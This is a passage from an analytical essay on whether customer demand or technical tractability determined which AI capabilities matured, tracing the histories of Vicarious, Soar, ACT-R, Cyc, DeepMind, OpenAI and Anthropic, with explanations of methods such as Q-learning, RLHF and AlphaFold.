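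George left Numenta in 2010 to found Vicarious with Scott Phoenix. Their main architecture, the *recursive cortical network*, represented an object's outline separately from its surface, so it could learn a letter's shape from a few examples and still recognise the letter when it was distorted or partly covered. In 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the twisted text that websites used to keep out bots. Investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos funded Vicarious for years while it had no product.

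In the late 2010s Vicarious began supplying robot arms for sorting and packing goods. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it for a reported $100 million, and George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind, which had also started without a product. If customers were the main obstacle to general intelligence, Vicarious's early freedom from them should have helped. It produced a good method for recognising shapes but little sign of general intelligence.

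### Soar and ACT-R leave the university

Two of the best-known academic architectures were sold differently. University researchers kept developing the architecture, while a separate company did most of the selling.

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It stores knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar treats the difficulty as a smaller problem, searches for a solution, and saves the result as a new rule so it can skip the search next time. In 1998 Laird and others started Soar Technology, which sold the US military simulated pilots and other characters for training exercises. A simulated pilot has to follow tactics, talk on the radio and react to an enemy, and developers wrote several thousand rules by hand to make one convincing. Those rules were about air combat, so developers had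 to write a new set for any other job.

ACT-R, also from Carnegie Mellon, is John Anderson's theory of how people remember facts and acquire skills. Carnegie Learning, which university researchers founded in 1998, used ideas from it in mathematics tutoring software for schools. The tutor has a list of the small rules that make up a skill such as solving an equation, and it compares each step a student takes with that list. It also estimates whether the student has learned each rule. Let *p* be the estimate before a step, *s* the chance that a student who knows the rule slips up, and *g* the chance that a student who doesn't know it guesses right. After a correct step, the new estimate is

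p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

If *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, one correct step raises the estimate to 0.75. The tutor then adds a little for what the student may have learned from the practice, and keeps setting problems until the estimate is about 0.95.

This works well for algebra because researchers can list the steps, and the software can check each one immediately. It is close to what Wei means by a verifiable task. It doesn't require a system that can learn a new subject unaided, and selling more of it wouldn't produce one. In both cases the part that matured was the architecture plus a lot of hand-written knowledge about one subject.

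Cyc belonged to a company, while Soar and ACT-R were university projects whose researchers could continue general research whatever customers wanted. If sales had held the architectures back, the two university projects should have progressed further than Cyc. Psychologists have learned a lot about human thinking from Soar and ACT-R, but neither became a general intelligence. Academics are also distracted by grants, teaching and the need to publish, so this comparison is only suggestive.

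### How much did sales matter?

Sales clearly took time away from general research. Catpolice says attempts to open Cyc to outsiders tended to lapse when there was project work to do, and Voss had to leave his own product company. But long-term funding didn't produce a general intelligence either, whether it came from MCC, a wealthy founder or some of the richest investors in the world. I think poor scaling explains more of the outcome than time lost to sales.

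A bigger budget would mainly have bought Cycorp more people to write rules, which weakens the objection that these designs were underfunded. Cyc's $200 million over 34 years is about what Anthropic took in every two or three days in the first half of 2026. But language models improve with more text and computing power, without anyone having to write down each fact. In terms of the earlier model, Lenat gave general intelligence a very high value, but its tractability under his method was so low that decades of effort achieved little.

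The products also added little to Cyc's general knowledge. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland Clinic project, one of Cycorp's best-known contracts, had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of Cyc's knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. He offered this as proof that general knowledge was useful in a narrow product, and it is fair evidence of that.

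These histories can't show what happens when the product and the general skill are nearly the same. Customers who wanted a virtual dog had no reason to pay for better reasoning about medicine, but those who want an AI to run long software projects are paying for planning and error-correction that many other jobs also need.

### The firms missing from the record

Cycorp and the others are a small and unusual sample. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) made the first count of active AGI projects and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, about half of them in private companies. Many of the project teams hoped to sell AGI itself as a product, though few named profit as a goal. Cyc, OpenCog, Vicarious, Soar, ACT-R and Numenta's architecture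 were still on the list.

The second survey searched more widely and concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first had missed 25 or more. Of those 70, 13 had stopped by 2020. Both surveys relied on public information, mostly in English, and Fitzgerald and colleagues treat their total as a minimum. Since researchers overlooked about a third of the projects that were running, they have surely also missed many that closed before the first survey.

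Lists of AGI projects probably omit some of the companies that would be the best evidence for diversion. A company that gives up on general intelligence and does well selling ordinary software has little reason to keep calling itself an AGI project, so it drops off the lists. Cycorp stayed on them partly because Lenat kept saying that its goal had not changed.

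## DeepMind and the money from Google

Unlike most of the companies above, DeepMind had methods that improved with more computing power and, from 2014, an owner that could afford to supply it. Google, which earns most of its money from search advertising, funded the London laboratory for years and asked for fairly little in return. DeepMind is therefore a good case for studying what an AGI group does when customers aren't setting its priorities, and what changes once they are.

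### Games and no revenue

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Peter Thiel's investment firm invested more than $2 million in early 2011, and Elon Musk added about $8 million in 2013. The founders gave themselves ten years to build an AI agent with the thinking power of a rodent, which had no obvious market.

They started with games. In 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. For each screen s and joystick move a, a neural network estimated Q(s, a), the points the program could expect to score from then on. After each move, the program adjusted its estimate toward

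r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the points it had just scored, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum is taken over the moves available there. The number γ is slightly below 1, so points in the distant future count for less. The program beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

Games were attractive for technical reasons. The score gives automatic, immediate feedback, a computer can play millions of rounds, and a loss harms nobody. DeepMind didn't try to sell the Atari program, so customer demand can't explain why this skill came first.

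DeepMind had no product, so it had to keep raising money from investors. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked spending so much effort on fundraising. Facebook offered more money than Google did, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in January 2014.

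### What Google used

Google was DeepMind's only real customer, and it used some of the research. In 2016 DeepMind trained neural networks on years of sensor readings from Google's data centres, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a site would run under different settings. Operators who followed the networks' recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Total overhead, which is all the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, fell by 15%. At a site where overhead adds 12% to what the computers use, about Google's average at the time, that saves 1.6% of the electricity bill. The saving was worthwhile for a company of Google's size, but it wouldn't have paid for DeepMind.

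WaveNet, also from 2016, generated speech. It built a recording one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of sound, and predicted each sample from all those before it. Language models predict the next word in much the same way. Listeners rated its American English at 4.21 out of 5, against 3.86 for the best earlier system and 4.55 for a human voice, so WaveNet closed about half the gap.

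The first version of WaveNet, DeepMind's speech generator, was too slow to use in a product because it needed about a second to make a fiftieth of a second of sound. A year later DeepMind had made it 1,000 times faster, and Google used the new voice in its Assistant. Curiosity about raw sound seems to have led to the first demonstration, but DeepMind probably spent a year on speed because it had a customer. Demand may therefore be better at predicting when a skill matures than when it first appears.

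### The plan to become independent

Hassabis and his co-founders soon wanted to leave Google. When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis hoped to make DeepMind a separate unit. Executives objected that DeepMind's only customer was Google, while the self-driving car business could expect many customers. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* cites Mallaby's account that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion toward a spin-out, and that lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years.

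The billion-dollar pledge was worth about £770 million in 2017. DeepMind lost £302 million that year and £470 million the next, even with Google paying for its services, so the pledge would have lasted perhaps two years. An independent DeepMind would have needed income, and the founders had two main ideas for earning it.

One application was health care, where DeepMind Health built Streams, a phone app that warned hospital doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula and no machine learning, so DeepMind's best-known product for outside customers did little to advance its AI. The group also did AI research with Moorfields Eye Hospital, training a system that read eye scans and recommended the right referral 94% of the time. That test used stored scans, and the system was still far from routine use in clinics.

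Streams also got DeepMind into trouble over patient data. Hellard reports in *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* that DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free hospital trust in London covered far more data than people first thought, including records of admissions, emergencies and radiology. In 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law by sharing the records of about 1.6 million patients. Google took over the Streams team in 2018 and retired the app in 2021.

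The other idea was to use AI for financial trading. DeepMind staff met the asset manager BlackRock in December 2015 to discuss the project, which they called DeepTick. The two companies explored a partnership, but DeepMind went on alone with a team of about 20 researchers and engineers. In simulations its system sometimes beat the market.

Accounts differ on how the project ended. In one, Google shut it down. In the other, from former employees, it fizzled out because markets proved too hard and Hassabis was more interested in other things. The difference matters because a veto by Google would not show whether AI could do the job. But both accounts could be true, since a project that had been making steady money would have been harder to close.

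Trading fails one of Wei's tests for a trainable task, even though its enormous reward and easily counted profit make it look like the ideal case for the demand explanation. The test requires the check to track real quality closely, but a strategy can make money on past prices by luck, there is only one history to test it on, and other traders adapt once a strategy starts to work. The team's size was probably not the problem. DeepMind's main paper on protein structure, published in 2021, lists 19 people as having contributed equally.

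Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 that they intended to separate from Google. The founders later suggested a legal structure like a charity's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had spent, and the talks ended in 2021.

### Turnover from other Alphabet companies

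DeepMind files accounts in Britain. They seem at first to show a research laboratory turning into a profitable business.

| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

The early losses came largely from salaries. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* puts staff costs at £398 million for 2018, nearly four times that year's turnover. DeepMind borrowed to cover the difference, and BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) reports that Google then waived £1.1 billion of the debt. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* lists the data-centre savings and the Assistant's voice among DeepMind's work for Google at the time.

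Turnover then tripled in 2020, though DeepMind announced no outside deals. Hellard quotes a source who told CNBC that the income depended on what Alphabet paid for internal services, which "can be entirely arbitrary". DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 defines turnover as payment from other companies in the group for research and development.

The amounts also follow DeepMind's costs closely. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, shows that turnover rose by £446 million and administration expenses by £381 million. The following year, turnover fell by £202 million and expenses by £277 million. From 2022 to 2024, turnover was between 7% and 19% above those expenses. This is roughly what would happen if Google paid DeepMind's costs plus a margin, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepMind's services suddenly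 became much more valuable in 2020.

The profits are weak evidence of whether DeepMind's capabilities had matured. Google still promises in writing to support the company for at least a year at a time. The accounts are an even worse guide to what the staff worked on, because other Alphabet companies employ them, and the directors wrote that combining with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023 had "no impact" on the company's operations.

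### AlphaFold

DeepMind's most important scientific result addressed a problem that neither Google nor any customer had asked it to solve. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists had for years been able to read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or longer.

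Hassabis started DeepMind's protein-folding project in 2016, soon after AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. He has often said that he looks for scientific problems with far too many possible answers to try one by one, a clear score to improve, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Protein folding, like Go, met these criteria, which mostly concern how tractable a problem is.

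Hassabis also cared about how important a problem was. He calls protein folding a "root node" problem, meaning that solving it opens up many others. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that three people familiar with the work said Hassabis had made a Nobel Prize a business objective. In the model of one laboratory, this corresponds to a founder placing a high value on something customers don't pay for.

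Public money did much to make the problem tractable. Researchers around the world had spent decades measuring protein structures and placing them in an open database, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, the training data had cost around $17 billion. Training the network took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount of computing even then.

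Biologists had also built the grader. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give entrants only the amino-acid sequences. Their main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 98% at the four distances scores 87. Entrants can't cheat by memorising answers, because nobody has published them.

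AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably touching, since a change in one requires a matching change in the other. A neural network combines these hints into an estimate of how every pair of positions is arranged. A second part turns the estimate into coordinates, and the system feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

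In 2016, the best entries scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold won in 2018 with a little under 60. DeepMind then redesigned the system, and in 2020 the new version scored a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. A score of about 90 is considered comparable to a laboratory measurement. The new version's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group.

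In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 350,000 predicted protein structures. A year later it expanded the free collection to more than 200 million, nearly every known protein. Millions of researchers have used it. AlphaFold reached maturity partly because of its reliability estimates, which biologists can use to see which parts of a structure need checking in the laboratory. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the team, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the biochemist David Baker.

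### Isomorphic Labs came afterwards

Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under Hassabis, in November 2021, a year after AlphaFold's success at CASP. Its first large deals came in January 2024, when Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million. These guaranteed payments were less than 3% of the nearly $3 billion that the deals could bring in total if the research succeeds.

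The skill clearly came before the sales. A defender of the demand explanation could say that DeepMind expected drug companies to pay eventually, and someone there probably had thought of it. But a laboratory chasing that market would have had little reason to give away 200 million structures. Drug companies had a much more direct commercial interest in the problem, and unpublished structures of their own, yet none of them solved it first. They also had fewer AI researchers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commercial interest.

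Sales have also lagged because knowing a protein's shape is only one step toward making a drug. Chemists still need a molecule that binds to the protein, does no serious harm elsewhere in the body, and works in patients. Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. Even on that schedule, the trials would have started five years after the CASP result.

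DeepMind shared less once it had a business to protect. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic and announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. Revenue didn't create this capability, but it affected who could use it. DeepMind at first offered the model only through a website that limited its use. After scientists complained, it released the code that November, but gave the trained network only to academics who applied for it.

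### Search as the source of funds and the product

Google's funding of AlphaFold depended on its search business being secure. Advertisers bid to appear beside search results and mostly pay when somebody clicks. A chatbot that answers the question directly gives people less reason to click on anything. Google declared an internal "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

The *Book review* says DeepMind fell behind around 2019 because it underestimated *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Mallaby says Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as engineering and brute force. Having no customers had let them pursue protein folding, but it also let them neglect language models for longer than a company with a product to defend might have.

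In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a separate American research group whose staff had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Hassabis ran the new unit, Google DeepMind. The *Book review* reports that around then he told Mallaby that this was wartime and that "OpenAI and Microsoft have literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Google DeepMind's main job became Gemini, a family of general models that Google released from December 2023 and soon built into search, where they generate summaries above the results.

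A model used in a search engine has to answer very quickly, cost almost nothing per question, get current facts right, and leave room for advertisements. Google's recent emphasis fits these requirements. Cai reports that Google's leaders promoted Gemini's low cost more than its abilities at the company's developer conference in May 2026, and that over the summer Google released three small, fast Flash models while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. Google may also have talked about cost because its models' abilities had fallen behind.

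*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best evidence that search affected which skills improved. An engineer at the lab said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and did not prioritize coding while rivals pulled ahead. Three engineers blamed this for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed three release dates. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) put Google's models about six months behind the best models in coding.

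Tractability alone doesn't easily explain this. Code was as easy to check at Google as anywhere else, and Google had more computing power than most of its rivals and an enormous amount of its own code. If ease of training were all that mattered, Google should have been level with them. The engineers were anonymous and speaking with hindsight, in a year when many of their colleagues were leaving, but a Google spokesperson also acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding. Six months is a short delay, though. Google's priorities affected when it became good at coding relative to its competitors, but probably had little effect on whether AI would become good at coding before, say, housework.

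### What happened to the science

Hassabis said in a 2025 interview that, if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and DeepMind would have done more things like AlphaFold, and perhaps cured cancer. Nobody can check what a slower DeepMind would have discovered, but its scientific work continued during the race. It produced AlphaFold 3 and AlphaEvolve, the system that Wei uses as an example, while its main task was building a commercial model.

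When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos in January 2026 whether he felt pushed to make money through things like advertising, he said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". By then Google had already been moving the laboratory closer to its products. According to Reuters, Pichai gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the additional role of chief AI architect in June 2025 to get models into products faster.

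On 5 August 2026 Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. A source told Cai that leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the change and expected it to make Gemini more product-oriented. Hassabis wrote to staff that he would spend more time on Isomorphic and that "the No. 1 application of AI should be to improve human health". People familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy.

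Several of the people behind DeepMind's best science had already left. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain, left on the day of the reshuffle with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company that will look for breakthroughs in machine learning, science and engineering. Google invested in the company and will supply its computing power.

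Google has since released Gemini 4 and is again one of the three companies with the strongest public models. The money behind Gemini looks less secure than it did. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that paid clicks grew by 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and 11% over the first nine months, which implies more than 12% in the first half. Advertisers paid 4% more per click, so income from clicks still rose by about 12% in the third quarter. But earlier in the year, Google's spending on data centres and equipment had pushed its free cash flow (the cash left after such investment) below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004.

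In late October, Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value in one day, its largest such loss, after it reported rising infrastructure costs and weaker search growth than investors had expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day* (2026). The same results showed strong demand for its AI cloud services. Cloud customers pay for models they can put to work. If cloud services replace search advertising as the main source of growth, Google will have more reason to invest in coding and less money to spare for problems like protein folding.

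## OpenAI and Anthropic: from research to assistants and coding tools

OpenAI and Anthropic had no search business to pay for their research. OpenAI relied first on donations and then on investors' money before it had products to sell, so its history shows what one laboratory worked on as its income changed. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. It has sold mainly to businesses, and its best-known product is a coding tool.

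### Games and a robot hand

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Much of OpenAI's early work resembled DeepMind's, including two systems that had no obvious buyer. One was a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat the world champions after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of practice against itself. The other was a humanlike robot hand, which OpenAI trained first to turn a block and then, later in 2019, to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand practised in simulations where friction, weight and size kept changing, so that it could handle a real cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand solved the cube in 60% of trials that needed 15 turns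 and 20% of trials with the hardest scrambles, which need 26.

The training methods became very valuable. Both projects used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, but limits how much the network can change in one update. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, showed how to train a system whose goal nobody can write down as a score. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a second network learned to predict their choices. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Neither method had customers when researchers invented it, but OpenAI later combined the two to make ChatGPT.

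### Investors, GPT-3 and the end of robotics

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment but capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When OpenAI announced the deal, it wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but "that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license its technology through Microsoft instead.

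The largest research bet of this period, GPT-3, was not tied to a product. OpenAI put Amodei in charge of the language model, which was about 100 times the size of its predecessor, and according to the newsletter Big Technology gave the project 50–60% of the company's computing power. The case for it was based on scaling laws. OpenAI published the results in May 2020 and two weeks later began selling access to the model through an interface that other companies could build into their software.

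OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 and keeping the model itself private: sales would help pay for research, the model was too expensive for most people to run themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. GPT-3 already existed when OpenAI gave these reasons, so the wish for sales can't explain why the model could write and translate, though it may explain what OpenAI did next.

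In October 2020, four months after sales began, OpenAI closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, disclosed the closure the following year and explained that progress was fastest where data was plentiful, which it wasn't in robotics. He added that a company whose mission was robotics would have carried on. OpenAI said that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, were speeding up its research more. Both explanations concern tractability. The timing is also consistent with a commercial motive, but OpenAI dropped robots even though their potential market was larger than that of almost anything else it could have worked on.

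Several of the robotics researchers moved to code. Zaremba and Jerry Tworek, who had both worked on the robot hand, co-wrote the 2021 paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-3 had already learned to write simple programs from pretraining, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. The researchers wrote 164 small programming problems with automatic tests. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one passed for 70.2% of them.

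Code had plentiful data and could be checked quickly, two advantages that Zaremba's team had lacked. It also had a ready buyer in Microsoft, which owned GitHub. In June 2021, GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant that used Codex to suggest the next lines of a program. A year later, it began charging $10 a month for it.

### What customers' requests did to GPT-3

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. If a customer asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI developed to address this problem.

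About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts it to raise

σ(r_better − r_worse)

which is the probability it assigns to the contractors' choice. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so that a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Finally, PPO adjusted the language model to give answers with a high value of

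r − β log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and p_old is the probability from the version that only imitated. The second term penalises the model for drifting toward strange answers that happen to please the reward model, and the number β sets the size of the penalty.

Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI tuned the full-sized model, the contractors preferred its answers to the original's about 85% of the time. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The tuned models were much better at doing what people asked, though the smaller one had no more knowledge than GPT-3. They did slightly worse on some standard tests, a loss that OpenAI reduced by mixing some pretraining back in.

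Most of the requests came from users of OpenAI's commercial interface, so this is one of the few cases where a laboratory has publicly shown how customers affected training. The researchers also tuned versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks that academics had assembled. Those collections contained many classification and question-answering tasks, partly because a program can score them. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of the versions tuned on those collections almost four times out of five.

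This result is the strongest evidence for the demand explanation in OpenAI's early history. If the company had chosen tasks for ease of checking, it would have focused on the academic ones. Instead, it paid people to judge open-ended writing because customers were asking for that. But demand played a role only after a much more expensive stage that customers hadn't influenced. It led OpenAI to make an existing ability usable, at little cost.

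OpenAI applied nearly the same method to conversations and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. A million people signed up within five days, and in February 2023 the company began charging for a better version. OpenAI now had a large consumer product, which it had said publicly in 2019 it would rather not build.

### Side quests

By the winter of 2025, 800 million people were using ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times and based on ten current and former employees, describes how ChatGPT's growth affected research at OpenAI. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and those who weren't working on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because their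 work was less relevant to ChatGPT. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer and the first author of the Codex paper, rejected this account. He said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true if most of that research was about language models, since a researcher with a different idea could then lack resources even though long-term research as a whole was well resourced.

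Two of the three departures described in the report do not show OpenAI holding back a capability for lack of customers. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left because he thought OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion. Andrea Vallone, who worked on how models should behave, went to Anthropic after being given what two people called an "impossible" assignment to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

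Tworek's departure does bear on the question. He had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, and he left in January 2026 after the company refused him more staff and computing power for *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting the old. People familiar with the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, objected to Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design more promising. Customers would pay well for a model that learned on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that he still employs people for editing and clipping partly because models can't improve with months of feedback as an employee does. So OpenAI refused to put more resources into a valuable skill at least partly because its leaders doubted the method, as the tractability explanation predicts.

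OpenAI's priorities changed again within three months. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reports that in March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI couldn't afford to be "distracted by side quests". OpenAI would concentrate on coding and business customers. It declined to comment when Reuters asked about the plan, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*.

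The best-known product to be cut was Sora, OpenAI's video generator, whose app had been a hit when it launched the previous September. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes it as power-hungry, unprofitable, and a source of legal trouble over deepfakes and dead celebrities just as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI announced the closure in a four-sentence post (Fortune, 2026). Video generation worked and the public enjoyed it, but it cost too much and earned too little, so this is a fairly clear case of a laboratory dropping a skill for commercial reasons. However, OpenAI moved the Sora team to robotics and *world models*, which predict how a scene will change, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Neither was a source of quick revenue, which complicates the commercial explanation.

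In April the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, left on the same day as Kevin Weil, who had led OpenAI for Science, and Srinivas Narayanan, a technology chief on the business side. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was dismantling the science group, and puts the company's run-rate revenue at $25 billion against a projected loss of $14 billion. By July the Chinese outlet 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) had counted at least 11 senior departures since April and linked them to the cuts. But that count includes Simo, who had ordered many of the cuts and left for health reasons, and three people from the data-centre programme who went to Meta.

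ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" after they had accused it of putting corporate interests first. The dispute was about how the company handled risks, so it is little evidence of which skills OpenAI chose to develop.

### Why Anthropic chose code

Anthropic decided early to sell to businesses. Amodei told Big Technology that this would give the company a better reason to improve its models, since a drug company will notice if a model's biochemistry improves from undergraduate to graduate level and somebody chatting for fun won't. Anthropic also lacked a product that people opened out of habit. Most of its revenue in 2025 came from companies that built Claude into their own software, and they could switch to a rival's model if it was better. OpenAI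 was less vulnerable to customers switching. Jenny Xiao, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users mattered more than whether the company had the best model.

Anthropic concentrated on code for two reasons, according to Big Technology. Programmers would adopt a good tool quickly, and the company could use the same tool to build its own models faster. The second reason has no place in the usual picture of demand, because the customer is the laboratory itself. It would have justified some work on coding even if nobody outside had paid. (Having AI build AI has since become central to Anthropic's plans.)

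It is hard to say exactly when Anthropic made this choice. Amodei worked on coding models before he left OpenAI, and his name is on the Codex paper. But in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he looked back over the previous three years and said he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". That suggests Anthropic followed early technical success at least as much as a plan.

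Anthropic's models were good at coding before most of its revenue growth. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Quinn Slack, whose company Sourcegraph sells coding tools, told Briefly's *The Trillion-Dollar Question* that it was "better than anything else out there" at writing code at length. An updated version released that October fixed 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs with tests, up from 33% in June. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was only about $1 billion at the end of that year. It reached $3 billion in May 2025 and about $4.5 billion in July.

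Anthropic didn't plan its most successful product either. Claude Code, which works through a programming task by reading files, running commands and testing the result, began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer in an experimental division that he compares to Bell Labs. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) recounts how Amodei, seeing how many staff used it, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to. Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025. Nolan's *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026) reports that people who had never programmed soon began using it to book theatre tickets and file their taxes.

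OpenAI is a useful comparison because code was just as tractable there. *Inside OpenAI’s Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (Zeff, 2026) describes how OpenAI lost its early lead. After Codex and Copilot, it turned to GPT-4, ChatGPT, images and general agents, and had no team building a dedicated coding product. Anthropic kept working on code, especially the large, messy codebases of real companies.

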